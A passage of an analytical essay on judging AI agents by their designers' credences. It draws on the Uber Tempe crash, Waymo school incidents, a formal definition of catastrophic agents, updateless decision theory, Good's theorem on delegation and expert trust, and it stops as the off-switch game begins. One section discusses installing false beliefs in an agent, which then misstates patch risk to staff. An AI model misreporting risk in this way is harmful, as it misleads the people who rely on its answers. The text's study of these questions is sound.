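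The EU's Court of Justice explained that older defence in 1997. A manufacturer can't rely on what was normal in its industry, because the test includes the most advanced knowledge. But that knowledge must have been accessible. The court's adviser contrasted a study in an international English-language journal with one by a researcher in Manchuria that appeared only in a local Chinese-language journal. It would be unrealistic to expect a European manufacturer to have read the second. Search engines and machine translation have since made such a study much easier to find, and an AI agent could read it in seconds.

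### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what the system detected and predicted:

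| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified her as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and not moving by turns |
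| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system tracked her for the whole 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It also predicted paths by assigning goals to objects, and crossing the road was not a goal it could assign to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's speed and direction, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian.

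Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system did not predict that anything would enter the car's lane. If we treat its predictions as its beliefs, it was right to keep going at about 44 miles an hour. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary, which was also reasonable if the object was stationary. An evaluator who relied on the system's predictions would find nothing wrong with its driving during the four seconds when it could most easily have saved the woman it hit.

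The car's sensor data gave good reason to predict that she would cross the road. When the sensors first detected her, she was near where the left-turn lanes began. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had reached the through lane next to the car's. Someone who remembered both positions would have seen that she was crossing. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. That software classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber ran the test itself, and because the new software differed in several ways, the test doesn't show which change mattered most.

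Slowing down slightly for an object it couldn't identify would have delayed the car by a few seconds. If a death is as bad as a million such delays, slowing is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of a death by more than one in a million.

Comparing the car with a careful human driver leads to a similar verdict, though the driver would have had slightly different evidence. The car detected her while it was still coming out of a curve, where the NTSB thinks even an attentive driver might not have seen her. But she would have been in an attentive driver's normal field of view from 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked hard within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time.

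In the last 1.2 seconds, the system did predict a collision. The car had about 22 metres left and needed about 27 to stop at the maximum braking Uber allowed. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, in case of a false alarm and so that the operator could take over. After that second it still wouldn't brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a crash, not when it could only make one less severe. The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour. We can criticize this decision even by the system's own predictions, because braking hard would have reduced the force of the collision.

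Uber also had evidence that wasn't in the car's sensor data. Its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators said they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them to handle it. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk. The car's predictions relied on a misspecified belief about how pedestrians behave, which Uber could have corrected with this evidence.

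The NTSB doesn't assign blame, but it named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

### Two investigations from 2026

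The NTSB is investigating two incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars and has published preliminary facts about both. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January. She had run into the road from between two stopped vehicles. The car was going 17 miles an hour where the limit was 25, and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries.

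The car may not have been able to see her until she came out, so the main question is whether it should already have been going more slowly. It had some evidence that a child might run out. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), notes that it was the normal drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so a car needs nearly three times the distance to brake to a stop from 17 miles an hour as from 10. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause.

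In the other incident, the adviser was wrong. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

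If the car trusted the assistant completely, driving on was right by its own credences. Whether its evidence supported that much trust depends on numbers that the NTSB hasn't published. Suppose that, before asking, the car was 90 per cent sure that the signals were on, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. By Bayes' rule, after a "No" it should still have thought there was about an 8 per cent chance that they were on. With children boarding the bus, that may well have been high enough to justify waiting or asking again.

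Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The Waymo car was the first to stop for it, so it did quite well compared with the traffic around it that morning. But a careful and competent driver would have stayed stopped, and by that standard the car did badly.

Waymo also had evidence from the rest of its fleet. The Austin school district had been reporting similar incidents since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the update, which led NHTSA to open an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

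## Judging by the designer's credences

Uber's engineers built into its self-driving car the assumption that pedestrians would cross only at crosswalks. An evaluator who judges the car's driving by that assumption is relying on a faulty part of the system being evaluated.

Marklund and colleagues make this argument about agents in general. Researchers often treat the prior in a mathematical model as a set of beliefs that the designer gives the agent. The prior is then part of the algorithm that determines what the agent does. Marklund and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to evaluate the agent relative to the prior, because the prior is part of what we are evaluating. They instead evaluate the agent relative to the beliefs of the designer or a third party.

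A designer who had installed the dogmatic prior, for example, would learn very little from hearing that the server agent was optimal under it. The argument also applies to language models. Nobody writes their beliefs in by hand, but the designer chose the data and training method that produced them. The designer still needs an agent's own credences to find out why it chose badly.

The mathematics works under either reading of the prior. In an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same three researchers treated the environment and the designer's preferences as random because the agent doesn't know them at first. But in that model the agent learns the true environment before it chooses a policy, so an average over possible environments no longer describes its beliefs when it acts. That average makes more sense as the view of someone still deciding whether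 to build the agent.

### What the designer doesn't know

In the newer model, the designer's prior covers how the environment responds to each action, what state the environment will be in when the agent becomes available, and which reward function represents the designer's preferences.

This uncertainty has two sources. Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of the facts, such as how often a supplier ships faulty patches. Specification uncertainty remains when the designer knows something in principle but hasn't worked out how to write it down. For example, a company might be able to say how bad any particular outage would be but not be able to code a general rule. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could specify their preferences completely if they had enough time, so on their account all uncertainty about the reward function is specification uncertainty. That is a strong assumption,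 because people often find out what they want only when they see the results.

Performance is the expected value

V(agent) = E[r(s₁) + γr(s₂) + γ²r(s₃) + …],

where r is the reward function, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow, and γ is a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The expectation covers everything in the prior, and also the policies that the design work might produce.

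Averaging over the policy as well can change the verdict a lot. Suppose a designer is equally likely to turn out to want fast servers or reliable ones, and an agent is worth 10 if it aims at the right goal and 0 if it doesn't. Before the designer has thought about it, an agent that aims at either goal has an expected value of 5. But a design process that identifies the designer's real preference nine times in ten has an expected value of 9, even though it always produces one of those same two agents. The extra value comes from the agent's goal usually matching what the designer wants.

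### Measuring how bad an agent is

An agent can have high regret and still be worth having, so regret doesn't show whether it does harm. Comparing the agent with the worst possible result isn't much better, because that result is what a capable agent trying to do harm would achieve. Marklund and colleagues are more concerned about an agent that does harm as a by-product of pursuing another goal, and they propose two other reference points.

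The first is the baseline value, the expected value without the agent. An agent that performs below this does harm on balance, though the harm may be as small as a broken vase. The orthogonal value is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, the sequence of states is independent of the reward function and comes from the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

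V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

With η = 0, this covers any agent that does no better than the baseline. With η = 1, the agent has eliminated the difference between the world as people have shaped it and one that does not reflect their preferences.

Marklund and colleagues work this out for a grid of 48 by 48 cells whose edges wrap around, so that moving off one side leads back in at the other. The designer wants the state of the world to be near one cell and far from another. At distance d from the good cell and d′ from the bad one, the reward is

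e^(−d²/50) − e^(−d′²/50).

Under the prior, each of these special cells is equally likely to be anywhere. The state starts fairly close to the good cell because of past human work. Without an agent, people move the state one step closer with probability 0.8 at each turn and otherwise leave it in place. The discount factor is 0.9.

The baseline value is about 7.8. The starting position contributes about 4.1, which is what the designer would get if the state never moved again, and further human progress adds about 3.7. The orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a cell chosen without regard to the designer's preferences is as likely to be near the bad cell as near the good one. Performance is therefore 0.5-catastrophic if it is 3.9 or less. An agent that achieves 7 is also harmful, but it is only just 0.1-catastrophic, because the threshold for that is about 7.02.

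A wrong position on a grid is not what people usually call a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues use the video game Minecraft to show that the definition matches the ordinary meaning of the word. A player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion blocks, each of one of 440 types. Choosing every block at random would destroy the city, but the result would still be far better than the worst possible one, which for a designer with a phobia of spiders might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. A program that described the player's city or the spider city would be much longer than the 12 symbols needed for random blocks. Marklund and colleagues admit that somebody could invent a programming language in which the ideal city had the shortest description, but they dismiss such languages as pathological. Leike and Hutter had the same trouble saying which universal machines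 are natural, though in this case ordinary languages such as Python probably all give similar answers.

Both reference values also depend on the designer's beliefs. If the designer thought the starting state had nothing to do with human preferences, its expected contribution would fall from 4.1 to 0. A designer who sees little value in the present world will therefore tend to set a lower baseline, and may count an agent as beneficial when other people would say it had destroyed something.

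The definition also uses average performance, so it can hide a serious risk. Suppose the baseline value is 100, the orthogonal value is 0, and a design process yields an agent worth 120 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The process's average performance is 108, which is better than the baseline and so not catastrophic to any degree, despite a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. If the values are right, a designer who maximises expected utility should go ahead. A designer who wants to know the probability of a catastrophe has to calculate it separately.

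### Judging the program instead of the act

A designer may see things that the agent can't. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines the claim that any goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward. It distinguishes subjective goals, where the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, from objective goals, where the preferences belong to a designer who supplies the reward. "Objective" here means only that the preferences come from outside the agent, and they might rest on more information than the agent has. The patch agent sees that an installation finished without errors, while the company also sees customers' complaints the next day, so two installations that look identical to the agent can have different values for the company.

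Bowling and colleagues show that the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the latest observations, can represent the designer's preferences exactly when those preferences meet five conditions. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and the fifth governs how the preferences treat delay. But Bowling and colleagues compare policies by the results each would produce in a given environment. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face also needs probabilities for the possible environments.

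The same is true of bounded optimality, which Russell and Subramanian proposed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) as a standard to replace perfect rationality. No real agent can always maximize expected utility in a complicated world, because working out the best act takes time. An agent that finds the right act too late may be useless, like their example of a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program for its machine and environment. Russell and Subramanian judge programs because "it is over programs that designers have control". To judge a program across a class of environments, they weight its value in each environment by that environment's probability.

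To see how this works, take the earlier example in which patches with a clean log are faulty 4 per cent of the time and patches with a warning 24 per cent. One program installs a patch only if its log is clean. Another analyses the code completely and installs only sound patches, but the analysis uses computing time worth 6 per patch. If a proportion w of patches come with warnings, the programs are worth, per patch,

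quick check: 6(1 − w)

full analysis: 10(0.96 − 0.2w) − 6 = 3.6 − 2w.

When half of all patches have warnings, the quick check is worth 3 and the full analysis 2.6, so the quick check is bounded-optimal, even though it sometimes installs a faulty patch that the full analysis would have caught. When more than 60 per cent have warnings, the full analysis is better. The designer has to choose before the patches arrive, so the choice depends on the designer's credences about w.

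Judging a program as a whole can even favour behaviour that has no advantage in any single decision. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, study agents that can't remember everything they have seen. In what they call the designer's approach, someone who observes nothing picks all the agent's decision rules in advance. In one of their examples, the agent also observes nothing and must follow the same rule at every step. It has two possible actions, and the best rule is to choose between them at random, taking one of them about 39 per cent of the time. Choosing at random never has a higher expected value than the better of two acts in a single decision. Here it pays because a rule that always gave the same answer would commit the agent to the same action for ever. (If the rule can change from step to step, Sinha and Mahajan prove that randomizing is unnecessary.)

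### Why a designer may want an agent with different beliefs

If an agent's installed beliefs are just a component, the designer should choose the ones that produce the best behaviour, and those may be false. They may therefore differ from the designer's own credences, even though the designer will judge the agent by those credences.

Espitia's *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) asks a similar question about employees. Organisations often hire people they know to be overconfident. In his model, an organisation chooses an employee who will see private information and act on it, and whose goals differ slightly from the organisation's. The organisation can choose how strongly the employee reacts to the information, which he calls the belief design problem. It can't choose an employee who is wrong about how common each situation is, or how often each signal appears.

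In one of his examples, a chief executive chooses a manager to set a subordinate's bonus, and the manager is reluctant to give low ones. Suppose the executive wants a bonus of 0 for poor work and 10 for good work, while the manager would prefer 2 and 10. Poor and good work are equally common, and the manager sees a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the bonus and their own ideal. The best bonus for each is the average of their own two ideals, weighted by the probabilities of poor and good work after the signal.

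| Signal | Executive's choice | Well-calibrated manager | Overconfident manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor work | 2 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Good work | 8 | 8.4 | 9 |

The overconfident manager believes that the signal is right 87.5 per cent of the time. Both managers pay 1 too much on average, but the well-calibrated one pays far too much after a poor signal and almost the right amount after a good one, while the overconfident one overpays by 1 after either. Because the executive's loss grows disproportionately with the size of the error, the average loss from the manager's bias is 1.36 with the well-calibrated manager and 1 with the overconfident one.

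Espitia proves that a well-calibrated employee is best only if the expected difference between what the two parties want is the same after every signal. The best employee can also be underconfident. In his other example, a nuclear plant's risk manager agrees with the director about serious dangers but wants to do too little about small ones. An underconfident manager trusts reassuring signals less and so keeps more precautions in place. But if the best employee would be extremely underconfident, the organisation does better to make the decision itself.

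A designer could use false beliefs in the same way to correct an agent's values. The agent that counts an outage as −50 installs a patch when the odds of a fault are below 1 to 5. The designer, who counts an outage as −90, wants it to install only when they are below 1 to 9. If the designer makes the agent overestimate the odds by a factor of 1.8, it will install exactly when the designer wants. Its choices about patches will then be perfect by the designer's credences, even though its probabilities are false and its values differ from the designer's. This trick is cruder than Espitia's because it makes the agent wrong about how common faults are.

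One reason to be wary of this is that installing patches will teach the agent how common faults really are, and its decisions will get worse as its credences improve. The false belief also affects everything else the agent does. If staff ask how risky a patch is, it will say about 17 per cent when the true figure is 10. Espitia avoids some of these problems because his employee makes only one decision and learns nothing from having been chosen for the job.

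Designers may also want an agent that is too optimistic about things it hasn't tried. Bowling and colleagues cite work by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter showing that maximizing expected utility alone can be strictly worse than optimism, because an optimistic agent explores more. A designer could get the server agent to explore more by making it overestimate what it would gain by waiting.

### Before or after the agent's observations

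The designer in the first patch example had a credence of 0.15 in a fault. Suppose the agent then runs a test that every sound patch passes and that a third of faulty ones pass too, and the patch passes. Starting from the designer's prior, the probability of a fault is now

(0.15 × 1/3) / (0.15 × 1/3 + 0.85) ≈ 0.056.

At that figure, installing is worth about +4.4, compared with −5 at 0.15. A designer who still used 0.15 to condemn the installation would be ignoring a test they would have wanted the agent to consider.

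The designer can judge at design time without making that mistake by judging the policy. The policy "install if the patch passes, otherwise wait" is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = +4 per patch in advance, compared with −5 for always installing and 0 for always waiting. So the designer's prior supports installing this patch whether the designer judges the policy before the test or the single act after it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes that the two methods often agree, because acting on updated probabilities is usually the best policy.

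They can disagree when someone else reacts to the agent's policy. Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging* gives the best-known case. Omega, an honest being that can predict your decisions, tells you it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Your choice now has no other consequences.

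In advance, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once you know that the coin came up tails, paying costs $100 and brings you nothing. Both calculations use the same prior and the same utilities, and differ only in whether they take the coin into account.

Similar problems arise without Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game equivalent to this one. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will be certain that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. So her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her cards, Bob can only say 0.5, and she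 loses 25 cents every time. To get this better result, she has to keep a low card hidden even though showing it would save her 25 cents.

### Should the agent pay?

According to updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent should pay. It should choose the policy that is best by its prior and follow it whatever it observes. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* contrasts this with the two main rivals, both of which recommend refusing. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, and evidential decision theory counts what the act is evidence for. After tails, paying neither causes a $10,000 reward nor is evidence that one is coming.

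The objection to the updateless view is that the agent knows the coin came up tails, so it would give up money for the sake of a situation that it knows didn't happen. An agent that cares only about what actually happens has no reason to do that. The reply that agents that pay do better on average doesn't meet the objection, because the average includes a case that the agent has ruled out.

Defenders have a more persuasive reply in a symmetrical version of the case. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900, and an agent that always refuses gets nothing. But the objector can also explain this result. If the agent thinks it makes the same decision whichever way the coin lands, then paying now is good evidence that it would have paid had the coin landed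 the other way, and so that it will receive the $10,000. In the original case, an agent that is asked to pay has no reward left to win.

The designer doesn't need to settle this dispute to decide what to build. Before the toss, an agent that will pay is worth $4,950 more than one that won't, and someone who thinks paying is irrational can still agree that it is better to build the agent that pays. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes the same point with a blackmailer who can predict the agent and releases a computer virus only if the agent would then pay. A designer who expects such blackmail should build an agent that refuses, even though paying may look better once the virus is out. So the agent may act wrongly by its updated credences while following the policy its designer was right to choose.

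This matters most for agents whose policies other people can find out. Anyone who has a software agent's program, including its owner, can run thousands of copies, which makes the agent's decisions much easier to predict than a person's. For routine patches, which don't react to the agent's policy, the designer can use either method.

### Which prior should count?

The $4,950 assumes that the designer gives heads a probability of one half. If the designer's credence in heads is h, the policy of paying is worth

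10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100,

which is positive when h is above about 0.0099. A designer who finished the agent before the toss should make it pay. A designer who had already seen the coin land tails should make it refuse. The agent faces the same request in both cases, so a rule that judges it by "the designer's credences" needs to say when the designer held them.

The designer also needs credences about many situations that will never arise. Imagine a second predictor that gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused Omega. If the designer gives probability m to meeting Omega and n to meeting the second predictor, paying Omega is the better policy only if 4,950m is greater than 10,000n, so meeting Omega has to be just over twice as likely. An agent that uses updated credences can ignore the other predictor once it knows which one it has met, but an updateless agent has to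 keep weighing both.

*Embedded Agency* raises a more basic difficulty, which is that following the earlier self's plan makes sense only if that self could foresee every situation. A Bayesian prior in a mathematical model contains every possibility from the start, but a real agent sometimes thinks of a new one, which its designer may not have thought of either. If a company built its agent before anyone had heard of a certain kind of attack, the company had no credence about that attack, so the agent has no earlier plan to follow.

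Marklund and colleagues also face a version of this problem. They fix the prior before the designer thinks about the details, so they count as uncertain many things that the designer could work out in a month. After that month, the designer would have different credences and might give the same agent a different score. The early prior suits their purpose of finding out what conditions make a design process dangerous. But a designer deciding whether to switch on the resulting agent should use everything learned since, including any test results.

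### When the designer is wrong

The obvious weakness of this standard is that the designer may share the agent's mistake, as Anthropic did in the security exercises.

Ignorance by itself does less damage than overconfidence. Suppose a designer isn't sure whether the fault rate is 0.05 or 0.25. Installing every patch is worth +5 per patch at the lower rate and −15 at the higher one. If the designer thinks the two rates are equally likely, always installing has an expected value of −5 per patch, so the agent should wait. If the true rate is 0.05, the company forgoes 5 per patch by waiting, but it can run tests and change its decision.

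A designer who is 99 per cent sure of the lower rate puts the value of always installing at 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 15 = +4.8 and will see little need for tests. But suppose this designer is right only 70 per cent of the time when claiming to be 99 per cent sure. An evaluator who knew that would put the value at 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 15 = −1 and keep the agent switched off.

Overconfidence is common among people who make decisions for a living. Espitia cites studies that found it in executives, investors, lawyers, doctors and entrepreneurs. He doesn't list AI designers, but it would be surprising if they were immune. His own theory also implies that an organisation may knowingly pick overconfident people because of how they will act. If a company's owners chose its chief engineer partly for her confidence, her credences are part of the company just as the installed prior is part of the agent. By Marklund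 and colleagues' own argument, anyone evaluating the company shouldn't use those credences as the measure.

They answer that the credences may come from a third party. An outside auditor may have seen many companies' fault records, and has less to gain than the designer from finding the agent ready. The auditor can also ask what the designer's evidence supported, as the NTSB did with Uber.

But a third party has a prior too. The two auditors who watched 29 installations without a fault still disagreed about the agent, and a company that could choose between them would choose the one who started out more optimistic. It would be fairer to pick the auditor and have them write down a prior before anyone has seen the results. Even then, it may be unfair to blame a designer on the basis of the auditor's credences if the designer had no access to the auditor's data.

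An auditor is also in a worse position than the designer to judge the reward function. The designer could, in principle, work out by reflection which reward function represents their own preferences, while the auditor has to learn those preferences from interviews and documents. The company might therefore take the fault rate from the auditor and supply the values of +10 and −90 itself. That works as long as an outage harms only the company. If the servers belong to a hospital, an outage could also harm patients, and neither the company nor its auditor can decide on their behalf how bad that would be.

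## When a better-informed agent should be left to decide

False beliefs can make up for an agent's bad values, but a designer usually has a simpler reason to let an agent act on credences that differ from the designer's own, which is that the agent will have seen things the designer hasn't. A designer whose credence that a patch is faulty is 0.15 can prefer, judging by that credence, that the agent act on whatever credence it reaches after testing the patch.

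### The value of free information

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard argument for leaving the decision to a better-informed agent in 1967. He proved that someone who maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by collecting free information before deciding. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024), Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931, and Ramsey had left another in an unpublished note.

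Suppose you will make one of several possible observations, e, and then choose an act, f. Good's result is

Σ p(e) × max EU(f | e) ≥ max EU(f),

where "max" picks the best available act and the sum covers every possible observation. The left side is the expected utility of deciding after the observation, and the right side is that of deciding now. The left side can't be smaller, because after any observation you could still choose the act you would have chosen at the start. You would change your mind only if another act had become better.

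The earlier test, which every sound patch and a third of faulty ones pass, raised the value of the designer's best policy from 0 to +4 in this way. If four-fifths of faulty patches passed it, a pass would lower the designer's credence in a fault only from 0.15 to about 0.12. The designer would wait whatever the result, so the test would have no value, though it would do no harm.

This calculation is the same whoever runs the test. If the agent starts from the designer's prior and updates correctly, its credence in a fault will be about 0.056 after a pass and 1 after a failure. The designer can't tell in advance what the result will be, but expects +4 from leaving the decision to the agent and at most 0 from deciding now.

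Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, lists several conditions for Good's theorem. The information must not change which acts are available or how good their results are, and the person must be certain to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. The theorem can also fail when the choice of act is correlated with the facts, as when someone like Omega has predicted the choice. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false".

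A designer's main worry in delegating is whether the agent will update correctly. Suppose the agent's credence in a fault after a pass is 0.02 when it should be 0.056. If an outage costs 90, the mistake doesn't change the agent's decision, because both figures are below the break-even point of 0.1. But if an outage costs 290, the break-even point falls to about 0.033. The agent would still install every patch that passed, and the designer would expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.05 × 290 = −6 per patch. So the designer could leave the decision to this agent when an outage costs 90, but not when it costs 290.

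### Reflection and total trust

When can a principal leave every decision to someone else's credences? Philosophers call the other party an "expert", which can mean a person, a machine or even a body of evidence. The traditional condition is reflection. If π stands for the principal's credences and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, reflection says that

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ.

A principal reflects an expert if, on learning that the expert's credences were ρ, the principal would adopt all of them. The designer reflects the agent that updates correctly, because if the designer learned that this agent's credence in a fault was 0.056, the designer would adopt that credence.

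*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that reflection is too strict because it rules out "modest" experts, which are unsure whether their own credences are the ones to follow. An agent that doubts whether it has read its logs properly is modest, and we might well want to use it.

In one of their examples, there are two possible worlds, a and b, and the principal gives each a credence of 0.5. The expert's credence in a is 0.9 if a is actual and 0.2 if b is actual. A principal who learns that the expert's credence in a is 0.9 can therefore work out that a is actual. The principal's credence in a should then be 1, not 0.9, so reflection fails. Yet the expert is closer to the truth than the principal in both worlds.

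The two are now offered a bet that pays +1 in world a and −1 in world b. Deciding alone, the principal expects 0 whether it takes the bet or declines. In world a, the expert expects 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 from the bet, so it takes it and wins 1. In world b, the expert expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it declines and gets 0. By the principal's own credences, delegating is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

With other bets the expert may add nothing, but it never makes the principal worse off:

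| Bet (result in a, in b) | Expert in a | Expert in b | Value if delegated | Value if decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | Takes it | Declines | 0.5 | 0 |
| +5, −1 | Takes it | Takes it | 2 | 2 |
| +1, −12 | Declines | Declines | 0 | 0 |

Dorst and colleagues replace reflection with a weaker condition, total trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E_π[X | E_P[X] ≥ t] ≥ t,

where E_π is the principal's estimate and E_P the expert's. If the principal learns that the expert's estimate of something is at least t, the principal's own estimate should then be at least t. The quantity can be a payoff, a cost, or simply 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, in which case the estimate is a credence. In the example, a principal who learns that the expert values the first bet at 0.8 or more will value it at 1, which is above 0.8 as required.

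They prove that three things are equivalent, at least when the number of possible worlds is finite:

- the principal totally trusts the expert;
- in every decision, the principal expects at least as much from the expert's choice as from any act the principal could pick now;
- the principal expects the expert's estimates of every quantity to be at least as accurate as the principal's own, on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

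A reasonable measure is one on which people always expect their own estimate to score better than any other particular number, so nobody expects to gain by misreporting. The proof also gives designers a quick check. If a principal totally trusts an expert, the principal's credences must be an average of those the expert might turn out to have. So a designer who has a credence of 0.15 in a fault, but is sure the agent's credence will end up between 0.01 and 0.05, doesn't totally trust the agent.

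Other philosophers have repaired reflection by having the principal adopt the credences the expert would have after learning that its credences are the expert ones. But this puts almost no limit on the credences the expert acts on. Suppose an expert's credence in world a is 0.2 when a is actual and 0.8 when world b is. If it learned which credences were the expert's, it would know which world was actual, so it satisfies this version of reflection. Left to decide on the first bet, it would decline in a and accept in b, for an expected value of −0.5.

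### Why an accuracy score isn't enough

An evaluator might hope to test for total trust by checking an agent's probabilities one claim at a time. Dorst and colleagues show that this can miss something. In one of their examples there are three possible worlds, to which the principal gives credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The expert passes the trust test for every claim about which world is actual, including claims of the form "q, given r". But a bet that pays +29, −3 and −13 in the three worlds has a positive expected value for the expert in all of them, so the expert always takes it. The principal values it at

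0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26

and would rather decline.

A better overall score can mislead too. In a simplified version of another of their examples, a designer thinks that 20 per cent of patches are faulty. An agent recognizes every faulty patch, but it also gives each sound patch a 40 per cent chance of being faulty. A common measure of accuracy is the squared distance between the credence and the truth, with lower scores being better. The designer expects the agent to score 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128, while giving every patch a 20 per cent chance of being faulty, as the designer does, would score 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

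So the agent is the more accurate of the two. But if the loss from an outage is only 20, installing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault is below a third, and this agent's credence never falls below 0.4. It would install nothing, while a designer who ignored it and installed everything would expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4 per patch. Despite the agent's excellent information, the designer shouldn't let it decide, and would do better still to ask for its credence and install whenever that is 0.4, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = +8 per patch.

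### One subject, and the same goals

Few experts deserve trust about everything. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster whom we would trust about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. They define a local version of trust, which covers only quantities that depend on a given question. A company could trust its agent in this sense about patches but not about hiring.

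Local trust can hold without reflection even when the agent has no doubts about itself. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, and a claim is true in cases 1 and 2. The agent is certain that the claim is true in case 1, certain that it is false in case 4, and 60 per cent confident in it in cases 2 and 3. When the agent says 60 per cent, the principal should think 50 per cent, because the claim is true in only one of those two cases.

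Suppose a bet wins 1 if the claim is true and loses 1.2 if it is false. The principal, deciding alone, would decline it. The agent would accept it in the first three cases, which is worth (1 + 1 − 1.2)/4 = 0.2 to the principal, so delegating is better than deciding alone. But a principal who could hear the agent's credence first would accept only when the agent was certain, which is worth 0.25. So even when a principal totally trusts an agent about some question, hearing the agent's credence and then deciding can be better than delegating.

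(Dorst and colleagues proved the link with accuracy for single quantities. In 2021 they could only conjecture that trusting an expert on a question is enough to justify delegating every decision about it.)

This assumes that the expert decides with the principal's utilities. If it doesn't, its better information may not benefit the principal. Suppose the expert in the two-world example treats a loss of 1 as a loss of only 0.2. In world b it values the bet at 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it takes the bet in both worlds. The principal's expected gain from delegating falls from 0.5 to 0.

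A difference between an agent's goals and its designer's does less harm when the agent is almost certain of the facts. If the agent counts an outage as −50 and the designer counts it as −90, the agent will install some patches that the designer would leave alone. If the agent knew which patches were faulty, it and the designer would never disagree about whether to install one.

### The off-switch game

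Sometimes the human is the better-informed party, and it is the agent that has to decide whether to defer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this case with a simple model. An agent is considering an act worth U to a human. It wants what is best for the human but doesn't know U, while the human does. The agent has three options:

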